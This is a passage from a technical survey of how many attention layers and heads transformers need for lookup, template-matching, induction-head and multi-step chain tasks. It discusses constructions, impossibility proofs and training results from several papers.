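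Another possible network fits the names better. After the parsing layer, l heads in the second layer can copy the rows of each question into separate slots at the position of its answer, and the rows of the query into the same slots at the last position. A single head in the third layer can then compare whole patterns, using a score of 1 minus the number of differing entries. The head can compute this score if it also uses the parts of the attention score that link content to position. Equal patterns score 1, while unequal patterns differ in at least two entries, so they score −1 or less and the ReLU removes them. A plain dot product would not be enough, because the pattern 1001 of ab shares two 1s both with itself and with the pattern 1111 of aa. This version needs half as many heads, but l² entries for the slots, or 25 for templates of length five.

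### What the constructions establish

All three theorems establish that, for every input size, there is a setting of the weights that gives the right answer on every input of that size. This puts an upper limit on the number of attention layers the task requires. It does not show that fewer layers would fail, which takes a different kind of proof. Chen and Zou have no such proof for in-context template matching, and they leave open whether two layers could be enough.

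Because of the one-hot positions, each input size needs its own network. With 100 questions, 100 answers and an equals sign, the network for two pairs has 209 entries per vector and the network for 100 pairs has 503. Yang and colleagues use the term uniformity for how far a construction may depend on input length. They ask that any such dependence be stated, since without limits it could make transformers appear able to solve problems that no computer can solve. Chen and Zou state theirs, and it is mild. Still, a theorem about a family of networks does not show that one network could learn the lookup on short lists and apply it to longer ones. An induction head is less restricted by input length, since its copying step only has to look one place back.

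#### Training

In template matching, training can fail to learn a weight that the construction in Theorem 5.5 sets by hand. The parsing head recognizes two Cs as equal because of a single diagonal entry in M_tt. If no training sequence contains a C, that entry is always multiplied by zero, so it doesn't affect the training error and gradient descent has no signal to change it. The construction sets the entry to 1, so its network labels CCD correctly. A network trained only on As and Bs may have a parsing head that works perfectly for those two letters but behaves arbitrarily on C and D.

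#### Efficiency

Chen and Zou did not try to minimize the number of heads or the width, and the alternative network for in-context template matching shows that one can be traded for the other. The required numerical range can also matter. Unlike a ReLU head, a softmax head gives every unequal token a little weight, and the total grows with the length of the input. Yang and colleagues bound the error of a head that must retrieve a 0 or a 1 from a single position. If the right position scores higher than all others by ln(8N), where N is the maximum length, the result is off by at most a quarter, which an MLP can round to the correct value. The required gap grows slowly, from about 9 for a thousand tokens to about 16 for a million, but no fixed gap guarantees this accuracy at every length.

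#### Uniqueness

A construction also does not show that its method is the only one. Some alternatives are trivial. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the vectors in the residual stream, along with all the matrices that read and write them, does not change what the model does. The weights then look different, but the attention maps stay the same.

Other solutions change the attention maps. In the network for "A=1 B=2 A=", the copying table contains 14 ones, but three are enough: one brings A to its answer, one brings B to its answer, and one brings the last A to the final equals sign. The second layer could also compare the equals signs as well as the questions. Every stored position would then score at least 1, and the answer entries would be 6 and 3 instead of 3 and 0. The output would still be correct, but the attention map would no longer show a clean match.

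Elhage and colleagues mention a second induction-head algorithm, which they describe as pointer arithmetic, for models that keep position information in the residual stream. In "A1B2A", a first-layer head at position 4 can find the equal tokens and retrieve their positions, 0 and 4. A second-layer head then attends one position after each of them. Position 5 does not exist, so the head retrieves only the token at position 1, which is 1. The first step is parsing. The second step selects by position, but the position depends on the input, so this step is neither copying nor matching as defined here.

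Both algorithms give the same output on this input, so we can't tell from a correct answer which one a network uses. But their first layers differ visibly. The copying head attends to the previous position in any text, whereas the head that looks for equal tokens links different positions only where a token repeats. On a sequence without repetitions, the copying head's attention map is an unbroken diagonal stripe, and the other head matches each token only with itself.

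## What one attention layer cannot do

A proof that a given number of layers is too few has to cover every possible setting of the weights, including those that look nothing like copying or matching. Chen and Zou give such a proof for one layer, using only four inputs.

### Four inputs with dependent outputs

In these inputs, A always comes before B in the list, the answers 1 and 2 come in either order, and the final question is A or B:

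| | Input | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A=1 B=2 A= | 1 |
| 2 | A=2 B=1 B= | 1 |
| 3 | A=2 B=1 A= | 2 |
| 4 | A=1 B=2 B= | 2 |

All four inputs end with an equals sign at the same position, so in a single layer the last position always forms the same query. What a head draws from an earlier position then depends only on the token there, since that token fixes both the score and the value. If xⱼ is the token at position j, the output at the last position is

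o = c + f₀(x₀) + f₁(x₁) + … + f₆(x₆)

where c is the same for every input and each fⱼ is some function of one token. More heads change the functions fⱼ but not the form of the sum, because the heads' combined contribution from position j still depends on that token alone.

Inputs 1 and 2 together contain one 1 and one 2 at position 2, one of each at position 5, and one A and one B at position 6. The same is true of inputs 3 and 4, and the other positions never change. The outputs therefore satisfy

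o₁ + o₂ = o₃ + o₄

and a linear classifier preserves this equation. Let gᵢ be the score of label 1 minus the score of label 2 on input i. A network that answers all four correctly has positive g₁ and g₂ and negative g₃ and g₄. But g₁ + g₂ must equal g₃ + g₄, which is impossible. This proves Theorem 5.2, that every single-layer network in the simplified model gets some question-answering input wrong.

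If the four inputs are equally frequent, a single layer can reach at most 3/4 accuracy. It reaches 3/4 if a 1 at position 2 adds 1 to the gap and a 2 there subtracts 1, a final A adds 1 and a final B subtracts 1, and a constant term subtracts 1. The gaps for the four inputs are then 1, −3, −1 and −1, so the layer gets only input 2 wrong.

The ceiling also applies to the whole task with two pairs, because its inputs split into groups of four like this one. The four inputs in a group share the same two questions in the same order, but the same two answers can come in either order and either question can come at the end. A single layer gets at least one input wrong in every group.

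The proof holds for any number of heads and any vector length, but only if the classifier is linear. An MLP at the last position could apply a nonlinear function to the sum and separate the four cases.

The final equals sign matters too. Suppose the input stopped at the last A or B and the network answered there. One ReLU head could then solve all four inputs, with A attending to position 2 and B to position 5. Such a head would use the part of the attention score that links content to position. It works only because A always comes first in these lists. If the questions can change places as well, the contradiction returns even without the equals sign:

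| Input | Right answer |
|---|---|
| A=1 B=2 A | 1 |
| B=2 A=1 A | 1 |
| A=2 B=1 A | 2 |
| B=1 A=2 A | 2 |

The first two inputs again contain the same tokens at the same positions as the last two. So the limit on ReLU attention would still hold without the task's closing symbol, although the published proof relies on it.

### Templates and shared labels

Theorem 5.4 applies the same reasoning to template matching. With the letters a, b and c, the sequences aa, bb and cc fit αα, and each letter occurs once in each place. Six sequences fit αβ, and each letter occurs twice in each place. Taking every αα sequence twice therefore gives the same letters in the same places as taking every αβ sequence once, so

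2(o_aa + o_bb + o_cc) = o_ab + o_ac + o_ba + o_bc + o_ca + o_cb

Dividing by six shows that the average output over αα equals the average output over αβ. If a network labelled all nine sequences correctly, the label for αα would have the higher average score over αα and the lower one over αβ. The two averages are equal, so no such network exists.

This works for any two templates. Swapping two symbols wherever they occur in a sequence that fits a template gives another sequence that fits it, so across all fitting sequences, every symbol appears equally often at each position. A sum of separate contributions from each position cannot express whether two positions hold the same symbol.

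However, the theorem guarantees only one error. With the 210 symbols in Chen and Zou's experiments, 43,890 of the 44,100 sequences of length two fit αβ, so a network that always answered αβ would be right 99.5% of the time without recognizing any pattern. If half the test inputs come from αα and half from αβ, accuracy is again at most 3/4, because for any two letters a and b, the outputs for aa and bb have the same sum as those for ab and ba.

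That last equation seems to conflict with Theorem 5.1, by which one layer can memorize any set of sequences. The theorem gives the network n heads and vectors with max(nd, d + n) entries, where n is the sequence length and d the number of token entries. It also gives every sequence its own label, and this condition is essential. With the mapping operation and one normalized weight vector per sequence, the classifier scores are:

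| Sequence | Label of aa | Label of bb | Label of ab | Label of ba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | **1.41** | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| bb | 0 | **1.41** | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| ab | 0.71 | 0.71 | **1.41** | 0 |
| ba | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | **1.41** |

Before rounding, the first two rows add up to 1.41 in every column, and so do the last two. The outputs are necessarily dependent, but each sequence still scores highest on its own label. If aa and bb had to share one label, and ab and ba another, there would be only two columns and the contradiction would apply. Of the 16 ways to assign one of two labels to each of these four sequences, a single layer fails on exactly two, this one and the one with the labels swapped.

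Datasets to be memorized usually include labels that many examples share, but Theorem 5.1 does not cover shared labels. Chen and Zou's memorization experiment also gives every sequence a different label. Shared labels are a problem only when the sequences are dependent. A few hundred random six-token sequences from a vocabulary of 500 will almost never be dependent, so one layer could fit any labels assigned to them.

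### More heads help with softmax attention

Chen and Zou state both impossibility theorems for a single layer "no matter how many heads are applied". This is correct for ReLU attention. Softmax attention divides every weight by a total over all positions, so the contribution from position 2 also depends on the token at position 6, and the output is not a plain sum of separate contributions from each position.

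With one softmax head the proof is easy to repair. Call the total on input i Zᵢ, and multiply each output by its own total. The products are sums of separate contributions again, so

Z₁o₁ + Z₂o₂ = Z₃o₃ + Z₄o₄

The totals are positive, so they don't change the sign of any gap, and the contradiction remains. Chen and Zou prove this in an appendix and leave the case of several heads for future work. With two heads, each output contains two different totals, and multiplying by one does not remove the other.

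In fact, two softmax heads can solve the four inputs. Call exp(score) the raw weight of a position, before the division by the total. The heads work as follows:

- Head 1 gives the first answer, at position 2, a raw weight of 1. It gives a final B a raw weight of 9, and its value matrix turns B into zero. All other positions, including a final A, get a raw weight close to zero.
- Head 2 does the same with the second answer, at position 5, and a final A.

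If the input ends in "A=", head 1 has nothing else to attend to and writes the first answer at full strength. Head 2 spends nine tenths of its attention on A, which adds nothing, and writes the second answer at a tenth of the strength. If the input ends in "B=", the roles are reversed:

| Input | Head 1 writes | Head 2 writes | Score of 1 | Score of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A=1 B=2 A= | 1.0 × answer 1 | 0.1 × answer 2 | **1.0** | 0.1 |
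| A=2 B=1 B= | 0.1 × answer 2 | 1.0 × answer 1 | **1.0** | 0.1 |
| A=2 B=1 A= | 1.0 × answer 2 | 0.1 × answer 1 | 0.1 | **1.0** |
| A=1 B=2 B= | 0.1 × answer 1 | 1.0 × answer 2 | 0.1 | **1.0** |

The scores behind these weights are moderate: 0 for the answer, about 2.2 for the question that draws attention away, and about −10 for everything else. The outputs for inputs 1 and 2 now add up to (2, 0.2) and those for inputs 3 and 4 to (0.2, 2), so the outputs are no longer dependent. Each head takes an answer from a fixed position rather than matching the final question with an earlier one, and the final question only determines how strongly the head writes that answer.

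#### Counting the heads exactly

Two heads are also the minimum here. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) proves this for endpoint selection, a task where the input contains two symbols and a selector bit, and the network must output the first or second symbol depending on the bit. In the four inputs above, the answers are the two symbols and the final question is the selector bit.

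Their main result is that one softmax layer with k heads and a linear readout can compute the parity of k bits, but not of k + 1 bits. To prove the limit, they write each head's contribution to the score gap as a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both sums of terms that depend on one token each. They then multiply the gap by all k denominators, which does not change its sign and gives a sum of products with k factors each. Each product therefore depends on at most k of the k + 1 bits.

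We add up this expression over all inputs, with a plus sign where the parity is even and a minus sign where it is odd. Each product leaves out at least one bit. Flipping that bit changes the sign but not the product, so everything cancels and the total is zero. If the network computed parity, the signed value would be at least zero on every input and positive on some, so the total would be positive. For k = 1, this amounts to Chen and Zou's proof for one softmax head. ReLU attention has no denominators to clear, so each term depends on one token however many heads there are, and extra heads do not help.

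For the positive half of the result, Rajaraman and colleagues choose weights that make the denominator of head j equal to c + j, where c is the number of ones in the input. With two heads and suitable numerators, the score gap becomes

(c − ½)(c − 1½) / ((c + 1)(c + 2))

which is about 0.375 for no ones, −0.042 for a single one, and 0.063 for two. The sign alternates with the parity, as required.

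The result also gives the number of heads for a slightly harder lookup, in which A and B can swap places in the list and the network still answers at the final equals sign. The correct answer depends on the parity of three bits (the order of the questions, the order of the answers, and the final question), so the task needs three heads. Rajaraman and colleagues use the same argument to show that a lookup with k hops needs at least k heads in one layer.

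These limits hold for vectors of any length and numbers of any precision. Enough heads can overcome them, since 2ⁿ heads can compute every function from n bits to one bit. Almost all such functions need at least on the order of 2ⁿ/n² heads. The proof is a counting argument that does not identify a particular hard function, and finding a natural task that needs exponentially many heads remains an open problem. Parity can be computed with only one head per bit.

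A more powerful readout can reduce the number of heads needed. In *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, Hsu and Xu (2026) replace the linear classifier with a polynomial of degree D and show that the model can compute the parity of n bits if and only if D times the number of heads is at least n. They credit Viswanathan with the two-bit case, in which one head detects whether both bits are 1 and another detects whether at least one is. They also point out that the original proof about endpoint selection fails if the network answers at the selector instead of at a fixed closing symbol. The four inputs above behave the same way.

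### A limit on the size of one layer

Arguments that assume a linear readout no longer hold when an MLP follows the attention layer. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) allows any function after the attention layer, including an MLP of unlimited size. Its argument relies on a limit on how much information the attention layer can bring to the last position.

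The argument starts from a two-player game called INDEX. Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob has a number i between 1 and k. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name her i-th bit. Since Alice does not know i, she needs a different message for each of the 2ᵏ possible strings, which takes at least k bits.

If a one-layer transformer could do the job of an induction head, Alice and Bob could use it to play. They write a sequence together, with Alice's bits in every second place. Bob puts a 0 in front of each bit, except the i-th, where he puts a question mark, and the sequence ends with another question mark. For the string 101 and i = 3, the result is

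0 1 0 0 ? 1 ?

An induction head at the last position finds the earlier question mark and retrieves the token after it, which is Alice's third bit.

Bob can compute this output himself after a fairly short message. At the last position, a softmax head adds up weighted values from Alice's tokens and from Bob's tokens, then divides by the total weight of both. Bob knows his own part. For each head, Alice has to send only the weighted average of her values, which is one vector, and the logarithm of her total weight. With h heads, vectors of m entries and p bits of precision, her message has at most a constant times h · m · p bits. It also needs at least k bits, and the sequence has n = 2k + 1 tokens, so

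h · m · p = Ω(n)

Ω(n) means that the product must grow at least in proportion to n. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector length and precision that grows like log n. The game gives no such limit for two layers because, after a copying layer, a single position can hold tokens from both players, so Alice can no longer summarize her part in advance.

The two-head solution above is consistent with this bound because it handles only lists of two pairs. It extends to k pairs with k heads if the input ends with the question instead of an equals sign. Head i gives answer i a raw weight of 1. It gives question i a raw weight of nearly zero if that question matches the final one, and 9 otherwise. As a result, the head writes answer i at full strength when the questions match and at a tenth of that strength when they don't. For a list of 100 pairs, this method needs 100 heads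 in one layer, while copying and matching need one head in each of two layers.

### Five ways to present a lookup table

The INDEX bound leaves open which feature of a lookup makes it hard. In *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Do Function Evaluation (Sometimes)*, Strobl, Angluin and Frank (2025) isolate that feature by changing only how the input presents the table. The table assigns a value to each key from 0 to n − 1. The input ends with a target key, and the network outputs that key's value at that position. They call a family of transformers concise if the product of the number of heads, the vector length and the precision grows no faster than some power of log n.

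Take the table that assigns 2 to key 0, 0 to key 1 and 1 to key 2. For target key 2, the right answer is 1:

| Presentation | Input | How one concise layer can find the value |
|---|---|---|
| Values only, in order | 2, 0, 1, then 2 | By its position |
| Key and value together, in order | (0,2), (1,0), (2,1), then 2 | By its key or its position |
| Key and value together, shuffled | (1,0), (2,1), (0,2), then 2 | By its key |
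| Key and value separate, in order | 0, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, then 2 | By its position |
| Key and value separate, shuffled | 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, 2, then 2 | It cannot |

For the first four presentations, Strobl and colleagues build networks with one head and only four entries per vector. They represent the number k by the point (cos 2πk/n, sin 2πk/n) on a circle, or use n + 1 points where needed. The dot product of two points is 1 if the numbers are equal and less than 1 if they differ. The gap shrinks as n grows, but hard attention, which puts all its weight on the highest score, can still detect it with precision that grows like log n.

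If a key and its value share a position, the head matches the target against the keys. If the table is in order, the value's position determines its key, so the head compares the target with the positional encoding.

With separate, shuffled keys, the value's position reveals nothing about its key, and the key is at another position. Here Alice holds the values and Bob the keys. There are nⁿ possible lists of values, so Alice needs n log₂ n bits, and the transformer would let her manage with at most 3hdp bits, where d is the vector length. It follows that

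h · d · p ≥ ⅓ n log₂ n

which is too large for a concise family. One softmax layer can match this growth rate with a single head and vectors of 2n + 2 entries. It gathers every token of the input into a separate entry at the last position, much like the mapping operation, and an MLP then does the actual lookup.

Strobl and colleagues also prove that hard attention cannot solve this version in one layer for n ≥ 4, and they describe the result as holding at any size. However, their definitions allow only one head per layer, and the proof relies on this limit. With one head for each position, hard attention could also gather the whole input at the last position, and an MLP could then do the lookup. The result, like Chen and Zou's theorems, must therefore be stated with the number of heads.

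Adding a second layer solves the problem, using one head per layer and seven entries per vector. The first layer copies each key to the position of its value, and the second matches the target against these copies. A flag of −1 lowers the scores of the key positions, so the head selects the value rather than the key beside it.

Copying is therefore useful because it brings a key and its value together when the input separates them and the position does not identify the key. If either condition is absent, one small layer is enough, and a trained network can solve the task without a copying head.

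#### Training on the five presentations

Strobl and colleagues also trained small networks with one attention head per layer. They ran each setting five times, with up to 10,000 batches of 256 random examples per run. For ten shuffled, separate keys there are about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ possible inputs, so training covered only a tiny fraction of them.

On the first four presentations, with 100 keys, the best one-layer runs reached between 99.9% and 100% accuracy once each token had eight entries. Two of these presentations, values only and separate keys in order, needed learned positional encodings, without which accuracy stayed near the chance level of 1%. The constructions show that two entries per token are enough when keys and values share a position, but the best runs with two entries reached only 15.8% with the keys in order and 8.2% with the keys shuffled.

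Many runs failed even in settings where the best run succeeded. With shuffled keys next to their values and eight entries per token, the best run got everything right, but average accuracy over five runs was only 24.8%.

For separate, shuffled keys, the results with 32 entries per token were:

| Number of keys | One layer, best run | One layer, average | Two layers, best run | Two layers, average |
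|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 82.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 69.8% | 38.8% | 100% | 99.9% |

One-layer transformers were nearly perfect with up to ten keys but did much worse with 20, while two-layer transformers made almost no errors. These results point in the same direction as the theory, but the lower bound does not explain why one layer did worse at 20 keys. For 20 keys, the bound requires a product of only about 29, and a single head with 32 entries and 32-bit numbers already gives 32 × 32 = 1,024. At that size, the bound rules out a one-layer solution only above about 360 keys. Strobl and colleagues suggest that the MLPs in their experiments may have been too small for the one-layer solution.

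The comparison also confounds depth with the number of heads, because the two-layer networks have two heads in total and the one-layer networks have one. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) notes that if the second of two single-head layers does not depend on the first, the model is equivalent to one layer with two heads. A one-layer network with two heads would have been a useful control.

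Wider networks did worse. With 100 entries per token and 20 keys, the best two-layer run reached 5.3%, about chance, although narrower two-layer networks had solved the same task. A wider network can reproduce a narrower one by leaving entries unused, so this failure must come from training. Some of the one-layer failures may have the same cause.

### In-context template matching with two layers

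One ReLU layer cannot solve in-context template matching, because the task contains the four-input problem. In lists such as "aa=1 ab=2 aa=", the questions aa and ab can serve as A and B. Chen and Zou believe that three layers are the minimum, because their two-layer networks did no better than chance in training, but they do not prove that two layers are too few.

The argument for one layer does not extend to models with more layers, because it requires that what the last position draws from each position depend on only one token. After the first layer, the vector at a position can depend on many tokens, so inputs with the same tokens in the same places need not give dependent outputs.

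For softmax attention, a proof that one layer cannot do the task would also have to limit the number of heads or let the input grow. For example, with two letters, two answers and two stored questions of length two, eight bits specify the input: six for the letters and two for the answers. The result of Rajaraman and colleagues implies that a single softmax layer with at most 256 heads can compute the answer in this case.

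*Selective Induction Heads* (2025) reports a similar pattern on another task, in which the model has to work out from the sequence itself how many steps back to look to predict the next token. Trained two-layer networks failed with every combination of heads. Three-layer networks learned attention patterns like those of a three-layer construction, even when the second layer had fewer heads than there were distances to choose from. This makes a shortage of heads a less likely explanation for the two-layer failures but does not rule out a problem with training.

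## How many layers a chain of steps needs

In a nested question, the answer to one lookup is the key for the next. If the input lists a→b, b→c and c→d and then asks for the item three steps from a, the answer is d. Chen and Zou propose such questions as an extension of their tasks and suggest a six-layer network that copies and matches three times, but they give no weights for it. They allow two layers per step, although three layers in total are enough.

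### Three steps in three layers

Without the arrows, the input is a b b c c d a, with positions 0 to 6. One layer copies each key to the position of its value, so positions 1, 3 and 5 then hold the pairs a→b, b→c and c→d. This layer follows a fixed table, so it handles all three pairs at once, and the residual connection keeps them available to every later layer. The chain then needs only three matching layers, for a total of four layers. At the last position, the first matching layer looks up a and gets b, the second looks up b and gets c, and the third looks up c and gets d. Each head has to write its result into separate entries, where the next head's query can read it.

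In that version only the last position looks anything up. The same head can also serve the stored pairs if every position compares its latest symbol with the stored keys:

| Position | After layer 1 (copying) | After layer 2 (matching) | After layer 3 (matching) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a→b | a→b→c | a→b→c→d |
| 3 | b→c | b→c→d | b→c→d |
| 5 | c→d | c→d | c→d |
| 6 | a | a→b | a→b→c→d |

In layer 2, the last position finds b while position 3 looks up c and retrieves d. In layer 3, the last position matches its b with the key at position 3 and retrieves the d stored there. The network follows two of the chain's three links at the same time.

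This table assumes the unmasked attention of the simplified model. In an ordinary language model, position 3 cannot attend to position 5 because it comes later. Instead, position 5 can attend to position 3, whose pair ends in position 5's own key, c, and store b→c→d itself. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this works whatever the order of the pairs, because the later of two neighbouring links can always attend to the earlier one. In the paper's model of attention, a position can combine with its neighbour, or collect everything held at an earlier position that shares a symbol with it. Under these rules, L layers can always follow 2ᴸ⁻¹ − 1 steps, and up to (3ᴸ⁻¹ − 1)/2 for favourable orders.

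The higher figure comes from positions that join links on both sides. Suppose there is a fourth pair, d→e, and c→d comes after both b→c and d→e in the text. The position of c→d can then collect both neighbours in layer 2 and hold the chain from b to e. After layer 2 the last position holds b, so one more match gives it e, four steps from a. Without a mask, every pair could attend to both earlier and later pairs, so their order would not matter.

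The number of steps that a network can follow therefore depends heavily on how it arranges them:

| Attention layers | Two layers per step | One copying layer, then one step per layer | Parallel lookups, any order | Parallel lookups, best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 31 | 121 |

The last two columns assume vectors wide enough to keep all the collected symbols apart.

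Tian and colleagues also trained three-layer transformers and tested them on pairs that did not occur in training. Accuracy was 100% on three steps, 46.1% on four and 25.1% on five. On four steps, the network got about 90% right when the third pair came after the second and fourth, and about 20% otherwise. If all orders are equally likely, a third of them are favourable, which gives an average of about 43%, close to the overall result. So the network failed mainly where, according to the rules, the information cannot reach the last position. A four-layer model in *Understanding the Language Model to Solve the Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Problem* (2024) learned to answer four-step questions, one step more than a purely serial method allows, by running two lookups in the same layer.

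### Pointer doubling

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, study chains of any length. Their k-hop task repeats the lookup of an induction head k times, each time using the most recent earlier occurrence of the token. In the sequence

b a e b c a b e b d e a

one hop from the final a leads to the b after the previous a. A second hop starts from that b, finds the b three places before it, and leads to c.

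Symbols recur in this task, so "b" alone doesn't identify the place to continue from. The construction therefore stores pointers to positions. The first two layers act as an induction head at every position, but store the place where the hop leads as well as the token there. In the third layer, each position attends to the place its pointer indicates and copies the pointer stored there, so its new pointer reaches two hops away. The fourth layer repeats this with the new pointers to reach four hops, the fifth reaches eight, and so on. The network needs only one head per layer and a fixed vector length, with numerical precision that grows like the logarithm of the input length.

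When the number of hops k is not a power of two, the network combines jumps of different lengths, such as 2 + 1 for three hops. The theorem gives the depth as ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2, where the brackets mean rounding down, but the printed proof does not quite achieve this. For k = 3, the formula gives three layers, but after three layers the pointers cover only two hops. The proof's steps do work with ⌈log₂ k⌉ + 2 layers, rounding up, which is the same number when k is a power of two.

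The nested question needed only three layers for three steps because matching on b takes the last position directly to the pair b→c, while a pointer takes it only to b. The exact number of layers depends on such details of the task. For example, a graph-search construction in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) searches 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead with k layers, for k ≥ 3.

#### The lower bound and its conjecture

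Sanford and colleagues also argue that a much shallower network cannot do the task. Their argument uses a model called massively parallel computation, in which many machines, each with too little memory for the whole input, exchange messages in rounds. According to a widely used conjecture, such machines need on the order of log N rounds to tell one cycle of N nodes from two separate cycles of N/2 nodes each.

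These machines can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its depth. A graph can also be written as a k-hop input in which every two hops cross one edge. In a graph with k nodes, k hops then cross k/2 edges, which leads back to the start if the graph consists of two cycles of length k/2 but not if it is a single cycle of length k. A transformer that solved the k-hop task with far fewer than log k layers would therefore let the machines tell these two cases apart in fewer rounds than the conjecture allows.

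The result applies to masked transformers in which the number of heads times the vector length grows more slowly than k. It gives only a growth rate for the number of layers, Ω(log k), and not the number needed for any particular number of hops.

#### What the trained networks did

Sanford and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks, with MLPs and normalization, on a mixture of tasks from 0 to 16 hops. The inputs had 100 tokens and an alphabet of four letters. Networks with two layers did well up to 1 hop, three layers up to 2, four up to 4, five up to 8, and six up to 16. This matches the depth formula if it rounds up, whereas the published version would allow seven hops with four layers. Doubling the number of heads and the vector length together helped about as much as adding one layer. The lower bound does not apply to these networks, because even the narrower ones had vectors of 128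 entries, more than the 100 tokens in the input.

The attention maps of the six-layer network also resembled the construction. On the 16-hop task, heads in layers 3 to 6 attended mainly to positions 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops away, compared with 1, 2, 4 and 8 in the construction. This comparison shows where the heads attended, but not whether the network's answer depended on those heads.

With only 1,000 training examples, a six-layer network learned a different method for three hops, in which heads in layers 4, 5 and 6 each followed one hop in turn. A network with more layers than it needs can therefore work through a chain serially even though a parallel method exists.

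Accuracy alone can also mislead. Doubling needs seven layers to follow 32 hops, but in a single training run on that task, *Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (2026) reports 61.3% accuracy for a six-layer network and 46.8% for a one-layer network. The one-layer network is very unlikely to follow 32 hops and probably gets much of its accuracy from informed guessing among the four letters.

### Chains that resist parallel lookups

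Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider the shortest chain, two lookups in a row. In their example, a prompt contains the facts that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas Chopin was born on 15 April 1771, followed by a question about the father's birthday. Answering it means composing two functions, "father of" and "birthday of".

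They prove that a single softmax layer cannot answer every such question if

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

where H is the number of heads, d the vector length, p the precision in bits and n the number of possible inputs to each function. The proof uses a communication game like INDEX. Even if the player who has to answer learns the father's name for free, the player who holds the birthdays does not know which one to send, and describing the whole list takes n log₂ n bits. Within one layer, the heads collect birthdays before the father's name has reached the last position, so they face the same problem.

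With 32 heads, 128 entries and 16-bit numbers, the theorem applies to lists of more than about 5,300 people. The guaranteed error rate starts near zero at that size and approaches one third for much longer lists. The theorem covers only one attention layer, although any function may process the heads' outputs. Three layers that copy once and match twice can solve the composition task, although Peng and colleagues suspect that deeper transformers share a single layer's weakness.

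#### A bound for several layers

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, prove a limit for deeper networks without relying on any conjecture. It applies to decoder-only transformers, the masked type used for language models. In their task, each step depends on the previous result and on an extra piece of information from the query:

iₗ₊₁ = zₗ₊₁(wₗ, iₗ)

Here iₗ is the result after l steps, zₗ₊₁ is the next lookup table and wₗ is the extra piece. The input lists the tables in reverse order, so the last table needed comes first, and the query comes at the end. The mask stops the positions that hold the tables from attending to the query. These positions lack the pieces w, so they cannot join their entries in advance as the stored pairs did in the nested question.

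For any fixed L, a masked transformer with L layers fails on a chain of L steps unless the product of its number of heads, vector length and precision grows like some power of the input length n. With L + 1 layers, a fixed number of heads and vectors whose length grows like a power of log n are enough. A small masked network therefore needs an extra layer for every extra step. An unmasked encoder needs only on the order of log L layers, so the difficulty comes from the mask combined with the order of the input.

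The theorem concerns growth and says little about networks of practical size. It rules out L layers only when

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so if Hdp were 1,000, the input would need 10⁷⁶⁸ tokens for the theorem to apply. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) extends the argument to networks that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, a variant that needs less computation.

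All these bounds assume the network answers in a single pass. A model that writes out intermediate results can read them back as input. Chen and colleagues show that one layer is then enough for their task if the model writes L steps. For the k-hop task, Sanford and colleagues prove that a small one-layer transformer must write at least k intermediate tokens, so doubling does not shorten the written chain.

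### Matching longer histories

The four-operation scheme leaves out MLPs and normalization, which can also change the number of layers a task needs. Higher-order induction heads are a clear example. In the sequence

A B C D B E A B

an ordinary induction head at the final B finds two earlier Bs, followed by C and E. A second-order head also compares the token before each B, so it selects only the place after "A B" and retrieves C. A head of order k compares the last k tokens. This is useful for predicting a Markov process of order k, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend on the previous k symbols.

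Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, compare several ways of building such a head. With attention alone, two layers are enough if the first has k heads, each copying from a different distance. With one head per layer, the window has to grow gradually. The first layer gathers two neighbouring tokens at each position, the second joins two such windows to cover four tokens, and the third reaches eight. A final layer then matches the windows, so the depth is about log₂ k. (Their printed formula, ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉, appears to omit this final layer, since it gives one layer for k = 1, where their own construction uses two.)

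With MLPs and layer normalization, three layers with one head each are enough for every k. The construction packs the last k tokens into one vector with powers of two as weights, as in the mapping operation with a single head. For k = 2, the history "ab" becomes (2, 1) and "aa" becomes (3, 0). A matching head with the query "ab" would give the wrong history the higher score, because (2, 1) has a dot product of 5 with itself but 6 with (3, 0). Layer normalization scales all vectors to length 1, which changes these scores to 1 and about 0.89, so the correct history scores higher. The first two layers compute the packed history up to the current token and up to the previous one, and the third layer compares them. But the construction needs roughly log T + k bits of precision per parameter for an input of length T.

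Rajaraman and colleagues also give a lower bound on the number of layers an attention-only network needs, assuming that every layer before the last attends by position only, as in copying. With one head per layer, three layers cannot form an induction head of order 6 or higher, and two layers cannot form one of order 4 or higher. In their experiments, full transformers with one head per layer learned processes of order 8 with three layers and order 4 with two. These orders exceed the attention-only limits, which suggests that the other components matter in practice. However, a network might also predict well without forming an exact higher-order induction head.

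*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduces the depth to two layers for every order, again with MLPs and normalization and still with only one head per layer. The constructions compare as follows:

| Components | Heads per layer | Layers for order k |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | k in the first, then 1 | 2 |
| Attention only | 1 | About log₂ k |
| Attention, MLPs and normalization | 1 | 3, later reduced to 2 |

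The description "gather the recent tokens, then match them" fits all of these networks, so counting the operations in a description does not give the number of layers a transformer needs.

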